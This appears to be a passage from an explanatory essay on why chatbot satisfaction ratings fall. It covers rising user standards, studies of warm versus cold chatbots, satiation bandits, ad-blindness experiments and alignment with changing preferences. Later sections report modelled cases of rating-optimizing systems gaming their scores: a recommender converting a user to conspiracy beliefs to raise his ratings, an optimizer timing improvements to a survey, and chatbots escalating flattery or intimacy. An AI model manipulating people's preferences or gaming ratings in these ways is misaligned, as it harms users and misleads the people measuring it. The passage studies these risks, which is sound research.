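| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The tool forgot things and repeated itself |
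| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the faults at first. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

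Willison (2026) points out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the models did not cause the problem. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's direct interface were unaffected. Claude Code had got worse although the model had not, and users had no easy way to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in Claude Code.

These incidents show that users can notice faults that a company's tests miss, but not how often such complaints are right. Companies publish this kind of account when they find a fault, and a wave of complaints with no fault behind it leaves no comparable record. Walker's article includes no tests of Gemini's answers, so the poll alone can't settle that case.

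*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to check such complaints by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed changed behaviour, not lost ability, since a model that skips the working may still be capable of it, but the user gets a wrong answer in both cases.

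### What users type next

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI and academic economists, is the largest published record of satisfaction with a chatbot. It drew on 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. It used a language model, rather than user ratings, to label exchanges good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message. According to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Excluding the unknowns, the share of good exchanges rose from about 75% to just over 80%.

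The labels are rough. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the researchers checked them on only 149 conversations, and that human judges hardly agreed with each other about quality, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random errors can't create a trend if they stay equally common, but the labels could drift if users changed how they write, for example if they stopped saying thank you or pointing out mistakes.

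Changes in topic probably explain little of the rise. The ratio of good to bad was above 7 for self-expression and 2.7 for technical help, or good shares of about 88% and 73%. Even if a tenth of all exchanges had switched from technical help to self-expression, the overall good share would have risen by only about 1.5 percentage points. Users may also have learned to ask better questions, and many 2025 users had not been users in 2024.

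If the rise is real, ChatGPT's answers improved faster than users' standards rose, perhaps because those standards didn't rise much. The rise may not continue even if the answers keep improving. Requests for information or advice had a higher good share than requests to produce something, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that people were increasingly using ChatGPT to get things done as well as to find answers. That shift alone could lower the ratio, even if ChatGPT became better at both kinds of request.

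### When the novelty wears off

To find out whether a chatbot's appeal fades, researchers have to keep the chatbot the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers made the versions warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was from 0 to 100.

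In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. It narrowed because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

Because the versions never changed, a decline in the chatbot can't explain why the gap between the two groups' ratings narrowed. Practice at answering is also an unlikely explanation, since everyone answered equally often and practice should have moved both groups' ratings in the same direction. But recalibration could have narrowed the gap, because people with a warm chatbot may come to expect warmth and rate the chatbot more strictly, while people with a cold one may come to expect less and rate it more generously.

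The participants' mood ratings help to separate the two explanations. They rated their mood before and after each conversation, and the warm versions improved it by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones on average. The mood benefit of the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session. A stricter standard for chatbots shouldn't affect how people rate their own mood, so at least some of the pleasure had probably faded. The evidence is not conclusive, because moods after talking to the cold versions also fell slightly over the sessions, though not significantly.

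The warm and cold versions scored almost the same on helpfulness, and the gap between them did not change significantly over the month. Fading novelty therefore better explains why someone finds a chatbot less charming than why a programmer finds its code worse. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and the personal group's helpfulness ratings did fall relative to the politics group's, by 0.28 points per session, or about 5 points over the month.

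People can also grow more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 1.9 points per week, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while enjoying it less. Low satisfaction with a job or a home predicts that people will leave it, but for these participants a falling rating would be a poor predictor of whether they stop using the chatbot.

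Smaller studies also found that users' first impressions of chatbots don't last. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. Over time, they found it less socially attractive and told it less about themselves. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, so practice at answering the survey questions could explain part of the decline.

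In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion spent four weeks with a new one. Their first ratings of the new companion partly reflected their view of the old one. In the second week, the difference between their ratings of the two grew significantly on 16 of 22 measures.

### Expectations and better models

The way a chatbot is described to people also affects how they rate it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an experiment that oversold a model to some participants, undersold it to others and described it accurately to the rest. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its apparent intelligence at 5.46 on average and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but a gap remained. The accurately informed group's ratings fell slightly.

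The group that expected most gave the highest ratings, but this does not necessarily contradict the idea that high expectations make people strict. Being told that a model is good differs from having used a better one. Someone who has heard praise may give a questionable answer the benefit of the doubt, while someone who has seen another chatbot solve the same problem knows what this one failed to do. An advertising campaign could therefore raise a new chatbot's early ratings, and their later fall would look like a decline in the product.

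*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) proposes that people judge each model against all their experience with chatbots. As other models improve, this standard rises, and people judge an unchanged model more harshly. The idea, like the hedonic treadmill, comes from adaptation-level theory.

The rule for the encyclopedia seller shows how this could affect ratings. Suppose that with each release, the level users are used to moves halfway towards the quality of the previous release, and that users answer 5 plus half the gap between the new release's quality and that level. Quality, in arbitrary units, rises by 2 with each of the first few releases and by 1 with each one after that.

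| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (c) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Level users are used to (a) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15.5 | 16.75 |
| Gap (c − a) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Rating | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.1 |

If quality rises by g with each release and α is the speed of adaptation, the gap between quality and what users are used to settles at g/α. A steady rating of 7 therefore means the chatbot is improving at a steady pace. If that pace halves, the rating drifts down towards 6, even though each release is still better than the last. This holds whether users enjoy good answers less or only rate them more strictly.

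Chatbots improved greatly over these years. In June 2023, GPT-4 was little better than chance at recognizing prime numbers. By late 2026, the leading models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Flat or falling ratings in that period would not be evidence that progress had stopped, because users' standards could have risen as the models improved.

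Inconsistent answers can also make a chatbot seem worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* cites 1993 research finding that customers give more weight to quality below their expectations than to quality above them. Suppose a shortfall counts twice as much as an equal gain. If half of a chatbot's answers are a point better than users expect and half are a point worse, the answers match expectations on average, but users end up half a point dissatisfied per answer.

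### Rating a frozen version

To isolate the effect of rising standards, researchers could have the same people rate an unchanged chatbot on the same kind of task before and after a better model appears. They would have to keep the whole product the same, including its instructions and default settings, since the faults in Claude Code arose without any change to the models. They should also set the tasks themselves, because users who try a better model may start bringing harder problems, and hide the version's name, in case people mark it down for being old.

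Even then, a fall in the ratings could come from fading novelty or practice at answering. The researchers could deal with this by giving a random half of the participants the better model to use between the two ratings. The results might look like this:

| Average rating of the frozen chatbot | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given the better model | 7.0 | 6.2 | −0.8 |
| People not given it | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |

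Novelty, practice and news about AI affect both groups, so they can account for the fall of 0.2. The other 0.6 comes from having used the better model. That figure would be an underestimate if people in the second group tried better models on their own. The experiment couldn't show whether people had become stricter or really enjoyed the old chatbot less, but it would rule out a decline in the chatbot.

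Having users re-rate frozen sample answers is a cheaper version of this test. Asking them to choose between the old and new models wouldn't replace these ratings, because users could prefer the new model without thinking any less of the old one.

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, which would give people access to a better model at random. Kirk and colleagues had the same people rate unchanged chatbots 20 times, but did not introduce a better one partway through. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* comes closest, treating 2023 and 2024, when better models arrived every few months, as a test of whether people's standards depend on chatbots in general. Its answer, given in the title, is that people have become pickier. But nobody assigned those models at random. The people who tried them first were probably keener on AI and had more demanding work, so their standards might have risen faster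 than other people's anyway.

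## Experiments and simulations with systems that optimize for ratings

If people get pickier as chatbots improve, a system that learns from their ratings has to keep improving to earn the same score. Models and simulations suggest what it might do instead. Companies have also run large experiments on how users adapt, but the best-known ones measured clicks, time or money rather than satisfaction.

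### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let b be the benefit a system delivers and a the standard its users judge it by, and suppose they report

r = 5 + (b − a)

After each period, the standard moves halfway to the benefit. Both start at 5, so users report 5. The table shows what happens if the system then permanently raises b to 8, and what benefit it would have to deliver to keep the report at 7.

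| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement: benefit (b) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Standard (a) | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Report (r) | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Report held at 7: benefit needed (b) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Standard (a) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the lasting improvement, the report slides back to 5 even though the service stays just as good. Holding the report at 7 takes steady progress, as in the example of successive chatbot releases. Here the benefit has to rise by 1 every period, reaching 16 by the tenth.

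Call the part of the report above 5 the surplus. It equals b − a, and the standard rises by α(b − a) each period, where α is the speed of adaptation (0.5 here). Each period's surplus is therefore that period's rise in the standard divided by α. Adding up the periods gives

total surplus = (final standard − first standard)/α

The lasting improvement raises the standard from 5 to 8, so it adds 3/0.5 = 6 points in total, whether it lasts for twenty periods or a thousand. Withdrawing it would eventually subtract the same 6 points, so optimizing for ratings favors keeping it. Switching back and forth between 8 and 5 can't add more than 6 points either, and the total keeps growing only if the benefit keeps increasing.

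If the optimizer's reward depends on a single survey in period 5, it gets the highest reward by delaying the improvement until then, because a new improvement is rated 8 and an old one 5.2.

The optimizer can't determine from ratings alone whether *a* affects feeling or only reporting. If *a* affects only reporting, as in the rescaling model, the service is still fully successful despite the falling score, and the optimizer should leave it alone. If *a* affects feeling, as in the treadmill model, something new might benefit people.

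### Letting a favourite rest

Variety can help only if getting used to one thing doesn't reduce people's enjoyment of other things. In the worked example, a single standard applied to everything, but many models of recommendation assume that people tire of each item separately and that their enjoyment recovers while they go without it. Researchers treat this as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the one it picked.

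Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s, which grows when the system shows the item and fades when it doesn't:

s(today) = γ × (s(yesterday) + 1 if the system showed the item yesterday)

reward = base − λ × s

Here γ is the share of satiation that lasts until the next day, and λ is how much satiation lowers the reward from the item. Suppose a song has a base of 8, with γ at 0.5 and λ at 3. If it is played every day, its rewards are 8, 6.5, 5.75 and so on towards 5, the same sequence as for the lasting improvement in the worked example. If the system alternates it with a second, equally good song, the rewards settle at 7, and with three songs they settle at about 7.6. Rotation can therefore hold the score at 7 indefinitely even though the songs don't improve.

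Liu and colleagues prove that rotating through all the items is the best policy when the items are identical in these respects. The system doesn't need to know γ or λ, because always picking the item with the highest current reward produces the rotation.

This greedy rule can fail when items differ. Suppose the only alternative to the favourite song has a base of 5. Over four days, a greedy system plays the favourite every time and gets a total of 8 + 6.5 + 5.75 + 5.4, or about 25.6. If it plays the weaker song on the third day, it gets 8 + 6.5 + 5 + 6.9, or about 26.4. The third day's rating is lower, but the total is higher because the favourite has had a day to recover.

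Planning every choice in advance soon becomes slow. In a simulation with five items and 30 choices, a complete plan took 1,610 seconds to compute, while planning up to 15 choices at a time took less than 2 seconds and earned a similar total. The system also has to estimate how quickly people tire of each item. The paper's algorithm does this by showing each item repeatedly at the start, which would use about 54 of 400 recommendations.

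In an earlier model, the recharging bandits of Robert Kleinberg and Nicole Immorlica, the reward depends only on how long ago the system last chose the item. In the version in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022), a longer rest never lowers the reward, and rest beyond a certain length doesn't raise it further. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021) reports that the greedy rule earns at least half of the best possible total if each extra day of rest adds less than the one before. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) credits Immorlica and Kleinberg with a planning method that can get arbitrarily close to the best total.

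Without that condition on rest, the greedy rule can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a dish is worth 1 point after a day's rest and 0.01 without one, and everything else on the menu is worth nothing. A greedy system serves the dish every day and scores about 2 points in 100 days, while serving it every other day would score 50.

### Fifty comics in two orders

These results are proofs and simulations, so they show what would be best if people tired of things the way the equations assume. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested with real people the simpler assumption that someone's liking for a kind of item stays fixed whatever they have just seen. Two groups of online workers read the same 50 comic strips from five series and rated each strip from 1 to 9. One group of 40 got the series in rotation, and the other group of 38 read ten strips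 from one series before going on to the next.

On average, readers rated all five comics series higher when the series rotated than when they came in blocks, though the order shouldn't matter if liking were fixed. The differences ranged from 0.05 to 0.57 points and were significant for three series. Daily comics readers gave higher ratings when the series came in blocks, while less frequent readers preferred rotation, by as much as 1.5 points for one series.

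The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling single ratings rather than people, so one generous reader's ten ratings of a series counted as ten independent pieces of evidence. With about 40 readers in each group, the intervals are probably much too narrow, and the split by reading habits leaves only 16 to 23 people in each comparison. Boredom is also only one possible cause. In the block order, readers reached the last series after 40 strips and may have been tired, and a political cartoon may seem better or worse next to a joke about office life.

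Ratings given along the way also didn't always match people's overall verdicts. Another group chose the next series themselves, and 81% of them felt that what they had read captured their preferences well. This was the highest share of any group, although two of the automatic methods earned higher total ratings. Only 63% of those who read in blocks felt that way.

People differ in how much variety they like, so a recommender that pushes novelty on everyone may serve some of them badly. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) studies the limit on how much novelty suits a person, and treats it as specific to each user. It uses two datasets, MovieLens for films and Last.fm for music. Records like these can suggest where the limit lies, but they can't show how people would have reacted to unfamiliar items they were never offered.

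### Artificial agents that get used to their rewards

Habituation looks like a nuisance in these models, both to the user and to the system trying to please them. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether it might help someone who is still learning what is good. They ran simulations with reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each agent learned from a subjective reward built from three parts:

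f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, such as food, Q is the value the agent already expects from the action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The second part produces habituation, because Q rises as the agent gets used to a reward. The weights w determine how much each part counts.

In a small grid with food in one square, agents collected 1,322 units on average when they learned only from the food, and 2,097 when they learned from the comparison with the aspiration level ρ. With ρ at 0.9, each visit to an empty square gives a subjective reward of −0.9, so the agent learns to avoid squares it has tried and moves on to new ones.

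Habituation helped most when the food moved. The plain agent valued the old food square so highly that it kept returning long after the food had gone, and it collected only 840 units. Agents with an aspiration collected 2,669, and agents with both an aspiration and habituation collected 2,846. Habituation had kept the estimated value of the reward low enough for the agent to give it up quickly.

The same features did harm in other settings:

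- In a larger grid where finding the food sent the agent back to distant squares, some agents with an aspiration took three steps to reach food that was one step away. They had come to value those distant squares so negatively that they avoided being sent there.
- When ten options were nearly equally good, comparison didn't help agents choose better, but it did lower their subjective reward.
- When the options kept changing, agents whose aspirations rose at every step collected the most objective reward, but their subjective reward kept falling.

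The advantage of agents with aspirations over plain agents depends partly on the choice of comparison. The plain agents explored mostly at random, and a standard method that deliberately tries uncertain options beat the agents with aspirations when the options stayed the same. Dubey and colleagues also searched for the best settings for each type of agent, which favours types with more settings to adjust. They acknowledge that their grid simulations are very different from human happiness.

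One of their findings applies directly to systems that raise reported satisfaction. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a positive subjective reward from every empty square, so it would probably never find the food. A designer who wanted only to maximize subjective reward would choose an aspiration of −0.1 or lower.

### Learning to ignore ads

Google has used a design that separates what users learn over time from their immediate reaction to a change. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads on the search page learn to ignore ads altogether. If they ran an ordinary experiment, giving a random group more ads for three months and comparing its clicks with everyone else's, any difference would combine the effect of today's extra ads with the effect of having seen so many before.

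The simplest solution is to show both groups the same page at the end of the experiment. Any remaining difference must come from what they saw earlier. The drawback is that getting the result takes months.

To measure the effect of learning sooner, the researchers ran a second experiment in parallel. Each day they randomly selected a new set of browsers that normally showed the usual page and gave them the extra ads for that day only. Suppose users in this new group click on 20 of every 1,000 ads, and users in the long-running group click on 17. Both groups see the same page that day, so the difference of 3 clicks per 1,000 ads reflects what the long-running group has learned.

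*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level and then stayed there. Their willingness depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

People whose browsers keep tracking cookies for three months may be unusual, which could distort the results. Hohnhold and colleagues make a good argument that this wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the changes so well. Clicks also involve no rating scale, so recalibration can't explain the result. But clicks don't show whether people who had learned to ignore the ads also minded them less.

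Facebook users seem to mind ads less than one might expect. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which a random group of users had seen no ads in their feeds for up to nine years. It measured how much 53,083 users valued Facebook by offering them money to go without it, and found no significant difference between users with and without ads. This may be because there was little for people to get used to, rather than because they had got used to the ads or to their absence. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads from users who had been seeing them, time on the platform rose by only 6%.

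### Clicks and charm that fade

A product change can raise a measure at first because the change is new, which companies call a novelty effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button opening Outlook.com with one opening the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. The gain then shrank day by day.

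The researchers believe that the extra clicks came from confusion, because people kept pressing the button hoping it would work as before. Microsoft stopped the experiment early. In another test, a bug showed people a blank page, and page views rose sharply as they tried to reload it. An optimizer rewarded for clicks would have treated both results as improvements. If such a gain later fades, that is weak evidence of hedonic adaptation, because people may never have felt any pleasure from the change.

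The opposite pattern is called a primacy effect, in which people use a feature more as they learn what it is for. Microsoft estimates both effects by checking whether the gap between the treated and untreated groups changes over time. This takes fewer resources than Google's design, but if the feature matters more at Christmas than in November, analysts can mistake a seasonal effect for learning. Grouping people by how many days they have used the feature introduces a different error, because those with the most days tend to be the keenest users.

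The fear with companion chatbots is that a system trained on ratings will become warmer, more flattering or more intimate each time its appeal fades. There is some evidence that the appeal does fade. In the four-week experiment with five fixed versions of a chatbot, the warm versions lost most of their lead in engagement. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief comparisons developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. They also used a language model to score 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and found that scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a 10-point scale.

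That trend fits escalation, but it comes from comparing different products and doesn't show that fading ratings caused it. The experiment also didn't let any chatbot respond to its falling score. People liked moderately warm versions best, which suggests that a system that kept adding warmth would soon lower the ratings it was optimizing for, though it could still escalate in some other way.

The experiment found a drawback that a satisfaction score would miss. People who used the chatbot for four weeks became more attached to it, but they had no detectable gain in psychological or social health compared with people who talked to it only once.

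### When the treatment changes the standard

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start of an experiment, including in how they use a rating scale, but they stop being alike if one group then receives something that changes its standard.

In the worked example, suppose the company gives the improved service to a random half of its users. In period 5, those users report 5.2 and everyone else reports 5.0, so the company concludes that the improvement is worth 0.2 points. With Google's design, the company would get two more numbers by swapping the services for a few people in each half for one day.

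| Report in period 5 | Old service today | Improved service today |
|---|---|---|
| Used the old service until now | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Used the improved service until now | 2.2 | 5.2 |

In each row, the improvement raises the report by 3 points among people with the same standard. In each column, having had the improvement for a while lowers the report by 2.8 points. The ordinary experiment compares 5.0 with 5.2, so it measures the sum of the two effects.

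Even the full table doesn't show whether the 2.8 points come from lost pleasure, a stricter standard or some of each. For ads, Google could stop at this stage because it cared about clicks and had measured the change in them. A company that cares about satisfaction needs other evidence, such as users' moods, whether they stay, or ratings of fixed items.

### Systems that change what people want

In the cases so far, people's standards have risen in response to what they receive. A system may also be able to change people's standards or wishes more directly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, each action can change both the state of the world and θ, the person's state of mind, which includes everything that affects how they judge the action.

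Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him one, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. His total rating becomes positive with the third one, so a system trained on the ratings people give at the time converts him, and he sincerely approves afterwards.

Making the system plan only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, because the conversion takes longer than that to produce a net gain. But a short horizon encourages clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. A system that plans further ahead can take the disappointment into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

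They then compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. The table applies four of them to the lasting improvement in the worked example.

| Standard that counts | Score in period 1 | Score in period 5 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 8 | 5.2 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The user's at the start | 8 | 8 | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
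| The user's at the end | 5.2 | 5.2 | Ignores what people objected to before the system changed their minds |
| The one they would have had without the system | 8 | 8 | Gives no credit for helping people to judge better |

Ordinary satisfaction surveys follow the first rule, and a then-test resembles the third. Converting scores back to the first survey's scale follows the second rule, which is right if only people's reporting has changed. If their feelings have also faded, the corrected score of 8 includes pleasure that they no longer feel.

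Another of the eight rules allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. This would protect Bob, but when the versions disagree strongly, the only permitted policy may be to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is right in every case, but they point out that people still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

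*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports an earlier simulation in which a recommender's score depended heavily on which of its users' preferences were used to judge it. One recommender scored 7.49 by its simulated users' current preferences, −0.08 by the preferences they had started with, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. With a penalty for shifting preferences, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty lowered the first score, the only one a live satisfaction survey would pick up, by about 2 points. The simulated users changed their preferences by a rule the researchers wrote, so the simulation shows that the problem can arise, but not how often real recommenders cause it.

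Newer proposals would limit a system's influence on people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would restrict how far and how fast a system may move those preferences away from the path they would have taken under some baseline. Where researchers can't observe preferences, they could compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a similar argument by Kanwal and Tran, who see regulating this influence as the main task of alignment.

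A limit of this kind would need care, because good service also changes people. The lasting improvement in the worked example moved users' standards by almost 3 points without any attempt to persuade them. If standards count as preferences, a strict limit would penalize the improvement just as it would manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* reduces this problem by focusing mainly on changes that leave people worse off, but someone must still judge whether they are worse off, and by which standard.

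### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company as wanting people to use ChatGPT only when it helps. According to brainai-pro's *Optimizing ChatGPT for User Support* (2025), OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable and was changing how it measured feedback to give more weight to long-term usefulness.

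These statements of intention don't show what rewards the company uses in training. The measures do have some advantages over a rating. Task completion depends mostly on the benefit and little on the user's standard, as long as the company can check it without asking the user. Return visits involve no scale for users to recalibrate.

But how often people return may depend on more than satisfaction. They may visit less often because a rival has improved, or more often because they have grown attached, like the participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment who wanted the chatbot more while enjoying it less. A company that measured satisfaction by return visits could easily record these attached users as its most satisfied.
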